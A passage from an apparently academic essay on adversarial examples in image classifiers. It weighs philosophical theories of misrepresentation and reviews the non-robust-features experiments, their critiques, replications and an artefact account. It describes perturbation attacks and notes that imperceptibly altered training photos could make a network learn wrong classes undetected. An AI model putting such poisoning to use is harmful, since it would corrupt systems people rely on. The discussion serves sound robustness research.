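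Measuring the correlation more carefully does not help to tell a different concept from a mistake. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on concepts of representation in several sciences, describes a person who wears prisms that shift the visual scene and who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's internal states carry as much information about the object as anyone else's, and the error shows up only when the person uses those states to reach for it. Similarly, a full record of which pictures cause the output "gibbon" would not separate the correct causes from the incorrect ones.

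One proposal is that training fixes what a network's label means, so anything outside that meaning that triggers the label afterwards is an error. Fred Dretske suggested something like this for animals and people in 1981. Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning stops, but this objection is weak for networks whose engineers stop adjusting the parameters on a known day. His stronger objection is that if a cow seen on a dark night triggers "horse" after training, it would have done so during the last lesson too, so the pupil may just as well have learned "horse or cow on a dark night". One can reply that the teacher would have corrected the pupil, as engineers correct a network in adversarial training, but this reply relies on what the teacher meant by "horse", so the standard of correctness is again a human one.

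Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, starts from the thought that cows trigger the symbol only because horses do, while horses would trigger it even if cows never did. Applied to a classifier, the theory has three conditions for the label "gibbon" to mean gibbon:

1. It is a law that gibbons cause the label.
2. Anything else that causes the label does so only because gibbons do, and the reverse does not hold.
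3. This dependence holds at a single time and does not concern which link came first. (Otherwise a dog's salivation at a bell, which depends on its earlier salivation at food, would mean "food".)

Suppose the perturbation works by adding something that GoogLeNet also uses to recognise gibbons. If we changed the network so that it no longer labelled gibbons "gibbon", the perturbed panda would probably lose that label too. But we could change the network so that the perturbed panda lost the label while gibbons kept it. In that case, the panda's label depends on the gibbons' label but not the reverse, and the network has made a mistake by a standard that does not come from human labels.

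If the perturbation works by some other route, the two links are independent. The second condition then fails, and the theory no longer implies that "gibbon" means gibbon. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa made a similar objection about brains in 1994, arguing that a well-placed microelectrode could trigger almost any symbol directly. A perturbation computed from a network's own parameters is rather like that electrode.

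A worse problem, which Fodor himself discussed, is that the label seems to mean a pattern of pixels rather than gibbons. Gibbons affect the network only through such patterns. If gibbons came to look different, they would stop producing the label, but the old patterns would still produce it. If the patterns stopped producing it, gibbons would stop too. So the link between gibbons and the label depends on the link between the patterns and the label. The altered panda image contains a pattern that produces "gibbon", so on this reading the network makes no mistake. And since different gibbon photographs contain different patterns, there may be no single link on which all the others depend, in which case the label has no meaning on Fodor's theory.

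### What the network was selected for

Teleological theories appeal to history instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains a thing's function roughly as what things of its type were selected for. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even when it is too diseased to secrete any. Similarly, a state with the function of indicating horses can be triggered by a cow in error.

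*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training a language model is a kind of artificial selection, because weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to survive. The same argument applies to classifiers. Training kept the parameters that produce "gibbon" because they matched photographs that people had labelled "gibbon", and altered pandas played no part in that success. On this account, a network that labels an altered panda "gibbon" has malfunctioned, so the label is a mistake.

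It is hard to say exactly what training selected for. Dretske's example was a kind of bacterium that lives in water without oxygen. Tiny magnets inside it align with the Earth's field and lead it down into the oxygen-free mud. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead it up into oxygenated water, which kills it. The magnets have misrepresented if their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both, because following the field led to oxygen-free water in the bacterium's environment.

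Detecting gibbons and detecting the pixel patterns that accompany gibbons in the training photographs would have reduced a network's loss equally. Defenders of teleological theories have ways of choosing between these two descriptions, but they disagree. Their standard case is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. On Ruth Millikan's theory, the frog's visual signal means "frog food", because food had to be present for snapping to feed the frog. Karen Neander argued that the signal means "something small, dark and moving", because the frog's eye cannot respond to nutritional value.

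An account of the panda modelled on Millikan's would make the label mean gibbon and the output a mistake. One modelled on Neander's might make it mean a visual pattern, and if the perturbation supplies that pattern the network is right. (Her theory also has a clause that favours distant causes over nearer ones, which might move the meaning back to the visible surface of an animal. Her side of the comparison is therefore less certain.)

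Using history to decide what counts as a mistake also has an odd consequence. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, revisit Donald Davidson's thought experiment about Swampman, an exact double of a living person that lightning assembles by accident. On the standard teleological theories, Swampman has no thoughts because nothing selected his brain states for anything. By the same reasoning, if a random number generator happened to produce GoogLeNet's exact parameters, its outputs would match the original's on every picture, but only the original would be mistaken about the panda.

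### Four tests

These theories disagree partly because they need to know what the perturbation does inside the network, and philosophical argument can't supply that. Four tests give "different concept" a content that not every function satisfies. Each concerns the pattern in the picture that leads the network to its deviant label:

- The pattern predicts the correct labels of fresh natural pictures.
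- Another learner can acquire it.
- It survives a change of training method.
- Someone can describe it without listing the network's verdicts.

Prediction matters because an extension filled in by coin tosses would be right about new cases only by chance. A pattern that keeps indicating gibbons in photographs outside the training set is at least connected with gibbons. But success on new pictures doesn't show which rule the network follows. Barman and colleagues use quus to make this point, since a finite set of new cases only extends a finite record, and many rules fit it. Nakkiran's f′ would also predict successfully, because it agrees with f on every natural picture. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the pattern belongs to gibbons or is an artefact of how the network processes pictures.

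One way to tell a concept from a mistake is to ask whether another learner can acquire the pattern, since concepts can usually be taught and an accident of one network's parameters usually can't. The second network has to extend the pattern to pictures outside its training set, because otherwise it may only have memorised the first network's verdicts. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argues that a model can learn from another model's errors, so even a network that passes this test may have picked up something about the first network rather than about the pictures. A concept can also be easy to teach and still be a bad one, as "grue" is. And a learner may fail because of its own limits, just as most people could not be taught to sort birds by colours they cannot see.

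Changing the training method tests whether the pattern comes from the method. Buckner borrows the idea from sociology, where researchers without a fully reliable survey method ask the same question in several ways and trust an answer more if it keeps coming up. The main weakness, he says, is that until engineers know which design choices produce which features, they don't know what to vary, and methods that look different may share the choice responsible. The methods may also all learn from the same photographs, in which case a trace left by one zoo's camera would appear whichever method was used. Landau and Keren add a more general caution, which also applies to teaching. Agreement between networks shows that they organise information in similar ways, but it doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because two networks can agree perfectly while the label in both could mean either "gibbon"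 or "gibbon or altered panda".

Requiring a short description is the most direct answer to the triviality objection. Any extension can be written out as a list, but few have a shorter description. Listing a classifier's answers for all four-pixel pictures takes sixteen binary digits, one for each picture. Only 255 strings have fewer than eight binary digits, so under any code, fewer than one in 250 of the 65,536 classifiers can have a description that short. Smith's sums easily meet the requirement, because "He adds without carrying" describes them all, including answers he has not yet given. That description is why his errors look like a rule.

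For a real network, however, requiring only a short description is too weak. GoogLeNet's parameters already describe how it labels pictures, and they are far shorter than a list of every possible picture with its label. A useful description would mention properties of the picture and let someone predict the label without running the network.

A simple description that fits a network almost everywhere can also be evidence that the exceptions are mistakes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that almost implements a simple procedure for judging whether two shapes are the same. Where the network departs from the procedure, it is natural to say that it misrepresents two different shapes as the same, which helps explain its wrong answer. So if GoogLeNet followed a simple rule for applying "gibbon" nearly everywhere but broke it at the altered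 panda, calling the panda a gibbon would be a mistake by the network's own rule. If the simplest adequate rule included the altered panda, that would be evidence that the network has a different concept.

What counts as simple, however, depends on the vocabulary. David Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that quus is "worse by a disjunction" than plus. But a speaker who grew up with "quus" would need a disjunction to define "plus". In *Not Enough There There*, Titelbaum (2010) argues that this dependence on language affects every account of how to draw conclusions from evidence, formal or informal. A short description of the network's pattern therefore shows only that the pattern is simple in the language used to describe it, and someone still has to defend the choice of that language.

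## Do the perturbations carry real information?

The main evidence that perturbations carry real information is the CIFAR-10 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a network on perturbed photographs that seemed mislabelled, and it classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. In August 2019, *Distill*, an online machine learning journal, published six comments on their paper, with replies from Ilyas and colleagues. One comment reproduced the result but showed that it did not hold for adversarial examples found in a different way.

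### Useful and robustly useful features

Several of the objections depend on the exact definitions, which add thresholds to the earlier ones. Ilyas and colleagues also scale each feature f so that its average square over natural data is 1, because otherwise multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful. The label y is either +1 or −1, and their definitions are as follows.

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.
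- A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where the infimum runs over every permitted perturbation δ of the picture x.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

E is the average over natural data. The infimum is the value under the most damaging perturbation of each picture. Because the last definition includes γ = 0, the average must be negative under attack, so the feature must point to the wrong class, not merely become uninformative.

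In this framework a classifier adds up its features, each with a weight w, and outputs the sign of the total:

C(x) = sgn(b + Σ w · f(x)).

Standard training lowers the loss by giving weight to whatever correlates with the labels. Nothing in the loss separates robust features from non-robust ones, so training doesn't favor a cat's ears over an equally predictive pattern that nobody can see. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each picture with the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can produce, so relying on non-robust features raises the loss.

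### An example with 10,000 pixels

Suppose a picture has a label y, which is either 1 or −1, and 10,000 pixels. The value of each pixel is 0.03y plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. A single pixel is almost useless for predicting the label, because its sign matches y only 51.2% of the time.

The sum of all the pixels predicts the label much better. Its mean is 10,000 × 0.03y = 300y. The noise is independent across pixels, so the variances add, and the sum has variance 10,000 and standard deviation 100. The sum has the wrong sign only when the noise shifts it more than three standard deviations away from the label's sign, which happens in 0.13% of pictures. A classifier that outputs the sign of the sum is therefore right 99.87% of the time.

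Shifting every pixel by 0.06 against the label is a small change next to noise with a standard deviation of 1, but it moves the mean of the sum from 300y to −300y and reduces the accuracy to 0.13%. If each pixel instead moved by 0.06 in a random direction, the accuracy would still be 99.86%. After scaling, the sum has a usefulness of 0.95 on natural pictures and −0.95 on the shifted ones, so it is a useful, non-robust feature by the definition.

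Goh derived the general formula for features that are weighted sums of pixels. The average under attack equals the ordinary usefulness minus a penalty, which grows with the limit ε and with the size of the weights. Here the penalty is 0.06 × 10,000 / 316 = 1.90, where 316 is the scaling factor, so the average under attack is 0.95 − 1.90 = −0.95. Goh also looked for useful, non-robust features in photographs of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. He broke the photographs down into basic patterns, from broad to fine, and measured how useful and how robust each one was. The finer patterns were less useful and less robust, and no pattern stood out as useful but non-robust. He obtained useful, non-robust features only by combining patterns, much as the sum combines 10,000 nearly useless pixels.

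In the pixel example, a shifted picture of class +1 has the same distribution as a natural picture of class −1, so no statistical test could tell the two apart. The classifier is wrong about the shifted picture only if something other than these pixels determines the label. Suppose that each picture also contains one large mark, with a value of +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time, and that people judge the picture by the mark. A shift of 0.06 cannot change the mark's sign. A classifier that uses only the mark is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the perturbation, while one that uses the sum is right 99.87% of the time without it and 0.13% with it. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that robustness and accuracy conflict in a simple setting like this one.

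The example also shows how a learner could learn from labels that look wrong. If we shift each training picture by 0.06 against its label and then swap the label, a person who goes by the mark will think 95% of the new labels are wrong. But the pixels match the new labels exactly as natural pixels match natural labels. A statistically ideal learner would learn the sum correctly and the mark with the wrong sign. Because the sum nearly always outweighs the mark, it would classify 99.4% of natural pictures correctly.

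### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues did the same with real photographs, where nobody knows the features in advance:

1. They trained a standard network on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. The network was a ResNet-50, a common design with fifty layers.
2. They chose a target class for each photograph. In one version the choice was random. In the other they always took the next class on the list, so that every cat became a "deer" and every dog a "frog".
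3. They perturbed the photograph in 100 small gradient steps towards the target class, and kept it within a distance of 0.5 from the original. The distance covers all 3,072 numbers in the photograph. If the change were spread evenly, each number would move by about 0.009, a little over two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.
4. They labelled the perturbed photograph with the target class.
5. They trained a new network from a random start on these photographs alone.
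6. They tested it on ordinary test photographs with the correct labels.

They repeated the procedure with photographs from ImageNet, which they sorted into nine groups of animals. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
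| Perturbed, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed relabelling gives the lower scores but is the better experiment. With random targets, what a person sees in the photograph has almost nothing to do with the label. With the fixed relabelling, what a person sees predicts the training label perfectly, since every photograph that looks like a cat is labelled "deer". A network that learned this visible rule would call the cats in the test set "deer" and score close to zero. But the trained network got 43.7% of the test photographs right, and its answers matched the visible rule on only 16.2%.

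As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the fixed relabelling with perturbations computed from an adversarially trained network. Such small changes rarely alter that network's answers, so these perturbations should contain few non-robust features. The new network trained on the resulting images got 5.8% of the ordinary test photographs right and followed the visible rule on 65.5% of them. The labelling scheme alone therefore does not produce the effect.

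They also tried a test set that other researchers had collected later, with a somewhat different distribution of pictures from the original. The networks trained on perturbed photographs got 55% right with random targets and 44% with the fixed relabelling. This makes it less likely that the networks had merely picked up a quirk of the standard test set, but the change in distribution was modest, so the results give little evidence of how they would do on pictures from a very different source.

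### Removing the fragile features

If non-robust features in the data cause the weakness, training data without them should produce a more robust network. Ilyas and colleagues could not delete the features directly, so they built new images that contain mainly what an adversarially trained network responds to. For each training photograph x, they recorded the activity in that network's last layer before the output. They then took an unrelated photograph from the training set and changed it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activity. They gave the new image x's label. Any other pattern in the image came from the unrelated photograph, so it could not help a learner predict the label.

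They called the result a "robustified" dataset and trained a network on it in the standard way. As a control, they built a second dataset by the same procedure, but using a standard network.

| Training | Ordinary test | Perturbed, limit 0.25 | Perturbed, limit 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, original data | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
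| Standard, robustified dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original data | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The training method was the same in the first three rows and only the data differed, so standard training does not produce the weakness on every dataset. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) also avoid concluding that the data alone are responsible, since networks of some designs might never learn a fragile feature that the data contain.

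The robustified dataset recovers only part of the robustness in the last row, and a recent replication, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), found a wider gap. When every pixel value could move by up to 8/255, an adversarially trained network still got 61.6% of the pictures right, but a network with standard training on robustified data got only 2.0%. Crawford and colleagues then applied the procedure again, using this second network as the source. The new pictures looked like the unrelated photographs they started from rather than the class in their label, so the network had apparently gone back to patterns that people cannot see. They conclude that robust features contain useful non-robust ones, and that standard training on robustified data cannot force a network to use the robust version. If so, whether a feature is robust depends partly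 on how a network processes it and cannot be determined from the data alone.

### Transfer and learning

The experiments suggest why perturbations transfer. If two networks learn the same fragile features from similar data, then a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both. Some network designs should be better than others at picking up the features that a ResNet-50 uses. Ilyas and colleagues predicted that those designs would learn more from photographs perturbed to fool a ResNet-50 and, after ordinary training, would also be easier to fool with such perturbations.

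They tested five designs and found, as predicted, that those that did better on ordinary photographs after training on the relabelled ones were also those to which the perturbations transferred more often. Five designs are not many, and designs that resemble a ResNet-50 might do well on both measures for some other reason. Better evidence for the link came from a critic, who made perturbations that do not transfer and checked whether a network could learn from them.

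### Goh's objection: leakage

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured a flaw in the random-target version of the experiment. A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can shift the feature slightly towards the target class, and a model may learn from that shift.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues illustrate leakage with a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and perturbations that can move it by up to 0.1. With random labels, the feature initially has no correlation with the label. After the perturbation, a cat has the value 1.1 if it is labelled "cat" and 0.9 if it is labelled "dog", while a dog has −0.9 and −1.1 respectively. The average of y · f(x), the label times the feature, rises from 0 to 0.1, which is enough for a learner to infer that high values go with cats. If every cat is instead labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the values are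 0.9 and −0.9 and the average is −0.9. The feature then strongly predicts the wrong class, so leakage cannot help the learner classify correctly.

To estimate the leakage, Goh took ten features from a linear classifier that he could prove to be robust, and trained a new linear classifier on the perturbed photographs using only those features. With random targets, it classified 23.5% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, where guessing gives 10%. He compares this with a total of 88%, but that matches the figure for the ImageNet animals. The total for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, so leakage explains a larger share than his comparison suggests. He also calls 23.5% a weak lower bound, because features from a deep network might reveal more leakage. One of the controls that Ilyas and colleagues ran also suggests leakage. With random targets and perturbations from an adversarially trained network,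 the new network reached 25.2%.

With the fixed relabelling, Goh's classifier was only 6.81% accurate, which is worse than guessing, so he found no leakage. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%. His other objection, about mixtures of robust and useless features, is a problem for the definition but, as explained earlier, does not undermine this experiment.

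### Wallace's objection: distillation

Wallace accepted the result but explained it differently. Engineers often train one network to imitate another by learning from its outputs, a technique called distillation. In the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, the first network determines which perturbation goes with which label. Wallace argued that the labels therefore leak information about the first network, and that the new network partly reconstructs the first.

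He showed that a network can learn to classify photographs from wrongly labelled examples without any perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, after which it got about 63% of the test photographs right. He ran it on the 50,000 training photographs, kept the 18,768 that it got wrong, and gave each one the network's wrong label. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled photographs got 49.7% of the ordinary test photographs right.

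He then trained a network to classify handwritten digits and used it to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

Wallace's smallest demonstration is in some ways the most worrying. He placed 32 points at random on a square and gave each a random label, so there was no pattern to learn. A small network memorised all 32. Wallace perturbed each point until the network changed its answer, labelled the perturbed points with the network's new, wrong answers, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly, when guessing would get about 16. Adversarial examples can evidently transfer a rule from one network to another even when the rule comes from memorising random labels.

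Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network cannot be copying the old one's parameters, because the experiment also works when the two have different designs. It must be learning the same features, as they had claimed. For example, a half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and mislabel a horse in a field as a frog. If a new network learns that association from the mistake, it has learned something that is often true.

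This reply seems right about the CIFAR-10 results. Wallace tested the new network on the same 32 points that the first network had memorised, so it could score well by recovering accidental patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested on photographs that neither network had trained on, where such patterns would not have helped. Distillation may well be how the information reaches the new network, but that information still has to hold for new photographs. The objection does show that the perturbed photographs need not contain anything peculiar to fragile features. Pictures of dresses, for example, can teach a network to read digits as long as the labels are consistent.

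Two years later, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gave a geometrical explanation of the same experiment. In its account, natural pictures lie on a thin surface in the space of all possible pictures, and the network's decision boundary runs very close to that surface. In the paper's example, the boundary passes just below the pictures of cats and just above the pictures of guacamole, so a perturbation pushes a cat down through the boundary or a guacamole up through it. If a new network trains on the displaced pictures with their adversarial labels, its boundary has to pass just below the raised guacamoles, which are labelled "cat", and just above the lowered cats, which are labelled "guacamole". The new boundary is therefore roughly where the old one was, with the original cats on the cat side.

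According to the paper, this does not necessarily contradict the account of Ilyas and colleagues. It makes the non-robust feature look less like a hidden sign of cats and more like a position relative to a boundary. But the new network also classifies photographs that were in neither training set, so what it learned about up and down at the training pictures must also apply to new ones. A direction that generalizes in this way meets the definition of a useful feature, whatever it looks like.

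### Nakkiran's perturbations that teach nothing

The distillation and geometrical accounts both seem to imply that a new network trained on any set of pictures pushed across the first network's boundary should learn about that boundary. Nakkiran found a set that does not have this effect, which is a difficulty for both accounts.

His idea was to search for perturbations that affect one network and leave similar ones alone. An ordinary search tends to change the picture in ways that mean something to every network. Pushing a photograph of a dog towards "plane", for example, may make it slightly bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design as the target network f, each from its own random start. His search then lowered the sum of two losses:

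L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the ten other networks.

The first term is low when the target network outputs the wrong class t, and the second is low when the other ten networks still output the correct class y. He then repeated the wrong-label experiment with the fixed relabelling, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/255.

| | Ordinary search | Nakkiran's search |
| --- | --- | --- |
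| Perturbation fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| It fools a freshly trained network with the same wrong class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network's accuracy on ordinary test photographs | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network's agreement with the visible rule | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new search fools the target network almost as reliably as the old one, but its perturbations do not transfer to other networks, including those that played no part in the search. A network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful from the perturbations. It learned to call cats "deer", as a person would have, so its accuracy was 2.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The labels were just as consistent with the first network's outputs as in the original experiment, so that consistency is not enough to produce the effect.

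Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result because Nakkiran's data fell on the trend line in their comparison of transfer and learning. As their explanation predicts, models did not learn from perturbations that did not transfer.

Another part of their reply is less secure. They stressed that networks trained on the relabelled photographs follow the non-robust features more than the robust ones, citing their own figures of 43.7% and 16.2%. Nakkiran's replication with the ordinary search reversed the order, with 23.7% for the true classes and 40.4% for the visible rule. When he measured perturbations over the whole picture, as Ilyas and colleagues had, he got 33.2% and 27.3%, which is closer to their finding. His networks and search settings also differed from theirs. The networks learned something from the perturbations in each case, but whether they relied on it more than on visible content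 depended on the experimental setup.

Nakkiran pointed out a disturbing consequence of the original experiment. Since class names are interchangeable, a network trained on the same perturbed photographs with their correct labels can learn the wrong classes. Someone could make a network label cats as birds and dogs as deer by imperceptibly altering every training photograph, and a person checking the data would find nothing wrong with the photographs or the labels. Based on the original figures, this would succeed on 43.7% of ordinary photographs.

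Both kinds of adversarial example exist. Some perturbations change features that help with ordinary photographs, and others exploit an accident of one network. Which kind a researcher finds depends on the search method. The panda image was altered with the fast gradient sign method, and ordinary gradient searches tend to find useful features, so a useful feature is the more likely explanation, though nobody can tell from the label "gibbon" alone.

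### Label noise and the black and white squares

Nakkiran's nontransferring perturbations show that accidents exist in a network trained on real photographs, which also contain useful fragile features. His black and white squares, described earlier, isolate the accidents, because the source of those images contains no fragile features.

The mislabelled squares make the network easy to fool, but only in combination with the slight noise in the pixels. The black squares differ from one another by at most 0.2 per pixel. Most are labelled "black" and a few are labelled "white", so a network that fits them all has to switch between the two labels within that small distance. Without the pixel noise, all the black squares would be identical and no function could give them different labels. The network would not need to switch if every label were correct. Nakkiran found both kinds of noise essential,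 and Engstrom and colleagues agree that standard networks stay robust on the squares when there is no label noise or overfitting.

Real datasets contain wrong labels too. Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found several in MNIST and CIFAR, and observed that adversarially trained networks fail to fit some of them. They gave theoretical and experimental evidence that fitting wrong labels makes a network vulnerable. But they reported that removing these labels is not enough to make a network robust, so the squares can account for only part of the weakness on photographs.

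*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) supports the mechanism in a related problem, predicting a number from noisy data when the true relationship is smooth. It proves that any method that fits the data exactly has a much larger error under perturbation than the best possible method. The error may not shrink with more data, even when the perturbations are much smaller. Methods that allow a looser fit avoid this extra error. The theorem is about regression, not classification, but it holds for much the same reason as for the squares.

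Label noise may also increase the use of fragile features, which blurs the line between the two kinds of weakness. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports an experiment that trained three network designs on Caltech101, a set of labelled photographs, with a growing proportion of random labels. Networks trained on more random labels favoured the coarse patterns in a picture less, and the study treats those patterns as the robust ones. So a network's reliance on fine patterns doesn't show that those patterns are informative, since random labels can also increase that reliance.

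### Replications in 2026

Crawford and colleagues repeated the main experiments on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on perturbed photographs classified 62.0% of ordinary test photographs correctly with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed relabelling. With Nakkiran's search, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give. The 2019 results from both sides therefore replicate, though the 33.4% is well below the original 43.7%.

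They also measured how often an ordinary search finds each kind of adversarial example. For each attacked network, they trained four others of the same design from different random starts. They measured how much the average output of these four changed between the original photograph and the perturbed one, then divided that change by the typical difference in output between natural photographs of the two classes. A score near 1 means the other networks respond to the perturbed picture as if it belonged to the other class. A score near 0 means the perturbation has little effect on any network except the attacked one.

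| Largest change to a pixel value | Successful adversarial examples with a score below 0.1 |
| --- | --- |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Many of the smallest perturbations exploit accidents of a single network, but almost none of the larger ones do. The size limit ε therefore matters as well as the search method. This fits the idea that a network's accidental weak spots lie very close to natural pictures, while changing a useful feature takes a somewhat larger perturbation.

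Two further findings suggest that the mechanisms are different. When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the perturbed pictures slightly, 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong class, but 85.7% of the nontransferring ones went back to the correct class. They also tried a training method that favours networks whose loss changes little when their parameters are disturbed. At a limit of 3/255, it cut the share of scores below 0.1 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the perturbation needed to change a useful feature stayed the same size, so the method apparently removes many of the accidents without affecting the fragile features.

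However, the score counts a pattern as a feature of the data if several networks with the same design and training respond to it, so an artefact that the design always produces would also score highly. The wrong-label experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because it tests on natural photographs. But it does not show how much of each perturbation is informative, because a network could still learn something from a perturbation that is mostly artefact.

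Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the wrong-label experiment on five collections of medical images, including tissue slides, ultrasound and X-rays. To a radiologist, the training images would look normal but mislabelled. Networks trained on them scored above chance on all five collections. They reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on a test for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Mouton and colleagues chose the target classes at random, so Goh's leakage may have contributed to these scores, and they did not measure it separately. On tissue slides, a network with standard training got 88.55% and an adversarially trained one got 76.08%, which suggests that the fragile features add something the robust ones do not.

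A feature that helps on average can still mislead on a particular natural picture. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases among the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, with no adversary involved. A standard ResNet-50 was wrong and an adversarially trained one was right on 4.28% of them, and the reverse was true on 10.00%. When Zhang and colleagues filtered out the finest detail, the standard network correctly labelled 31.8% of the photographs that it alone had got wrong. They conclude that the fine detail had been misleading it.

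Some recovery was to be expected, though, because they had picked photographs that the network got wrong, and almost any change to a picture will correct some errors. In a more informative second experiment, they added the fine detail from a photograph that the network got wrong to the coarse content of one that it got right. The network gave the combined picture the first photograph's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. At least in these photographs, then, the effect of the fine detail depends on how it lines up with the rest of the picture, whereas a patch of fur might indicate the same class in any picture.

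Mouton and colleagues also tested whether the fragile features survive blurring, added noise, contrast changes and compression. On tissue slides, the standard network's accuracy fell from 88.55% to 24.89%, while the adversarially trained network still scored 45.78%. The networks that had learned only from perturbations fell to slightly above chance on four of the five image collections but still did well on the fifth, pneumonia. These tests show that the features are easy to damage, but not whether they are a real sign of disease, because blurring a slide can erase a faint pattern that was reliable before. Images from another hospital would be a fairer test, because there the pattern could survive intact and still turn out to be an artifact of one laboratory's scanner. Mouton and colleagues list that test among those they have not yet run.

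## Artefacts of the network's processing

Buckner proposed that some of the patterns in adversarial examples are artefacts, which arise from the interaction between an instrument and its input. Arguments about adversarial examples tend to consider only two other possibilities, that a pattern is signal, a real property of the thing in the picture, or noise, an accident of the training sample. Artefacts are systematic, so they can help with prediction, but they are not properties of the input alone. If the altered panda is labelled a gibbon because of an artefact, many networks might share the pattern responsible and use it successfully on new photographs, but we could still learn little about gibbons from it.

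A lens flare in a photograph is a familiar artefact. It shows roughly where a lamp is and how bright it is, but its shape and colours depend as much on the lens as on the lamp. Another is the Doppler effect, which makes a passing train's horn seem to drop in pitch although the horn sounds the same note throughout.

### The Gibbs overshoot

Buckner's most exact example comes from signal processing. A Fourier series approximates a repeating signal by adding up sine waves. For a square wave, which jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, the series is

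(4/π) × (sin x + ⅓ sin 3x + ⅕ sin 5x + …).

Adding more waves makes the sum fit the flat stretches of the signal better. But just after each jump up, the sum overshoots the flat top before it settles, an effect called the Gibbs phenomenon.

| Number of sine waves | Highest value of the sum | Distance of the peak from the jump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.182 | 1/20 of a period |
| 125 | 1.179 | 1/500 of a period |

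The signal itself never exceeds 1. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but its height stays at about 9% of the size of the jump.

Someone who had only the sum could use the overshoot to locate the signal's jumps, but if they used it to estimate the signal's height, they would be wrong by 0.18 however many waves they added. The overshoot depends on both the jump and the way the sum approximates it. Repeating the calculation reproduces it exactly, so it isn't random. Averaging the successive sums uses the same sine waves but gives a curve that never rises above 1, so the overshoot isn't in the signal either.

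Buckner thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the last layers of a deep network contain patterns of this kind. If so, a non-robust feature might be a good sign of gibbons in ordinary photographs, as the overshoot is a good sign of a jump, but still be badly misleading about a particular picture.

### How to detect an artefact

The most direct way to show that a pattern is an artefact is to find its cause. Early networks for generating pictures, for example, left a faint checkerboard over their output. In 2016 researchers traced the checkerboard to the step size the networks used when enlarging a small picture, and removed it by enlarging the picture differently. Buckner wants researchers to do the same for non-robust features by sorting them into types, starting with the ensembles and containments that Goh described, and then working out which design choices produce each type.

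He also recommends comparing different methods, which is the idea behind one of the four tests above. The Gibbs overshoot fails such a comparison because averaging the sums removes it.

Buckner's remaining proposal is to intervene on the pattern and see whether anything else changes. When he lived in Germany, flickering sunlight in one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in Germany, so an aura predicted perfectly that he was in that forest. But preventing the aura with medication would not have changed the forest. By contrast, if a network found a pattern in proteins that let chemists produce a particular fold on purpose, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was not an artefact. Buckner grants that the requirement may be too strict, since some sciences do without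 such interventions.

This criterion is too strict for photographs. Painting out a gibbon's ears in a picture does nothing to the gibbon, but the ears are not an artefact. Changing the scene and checking whether the pattern in the picture changes doesn't reliably identify artefacts either, because switching off a lamp removes the lens flare it causes. Changing the instrument and leaving the scene alone is more informative, since a new lens alters the flare but not the lamp. For classifiers, this means keeping the photographs fixed and changing the network or the way it learns.

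### Dependence on purpose

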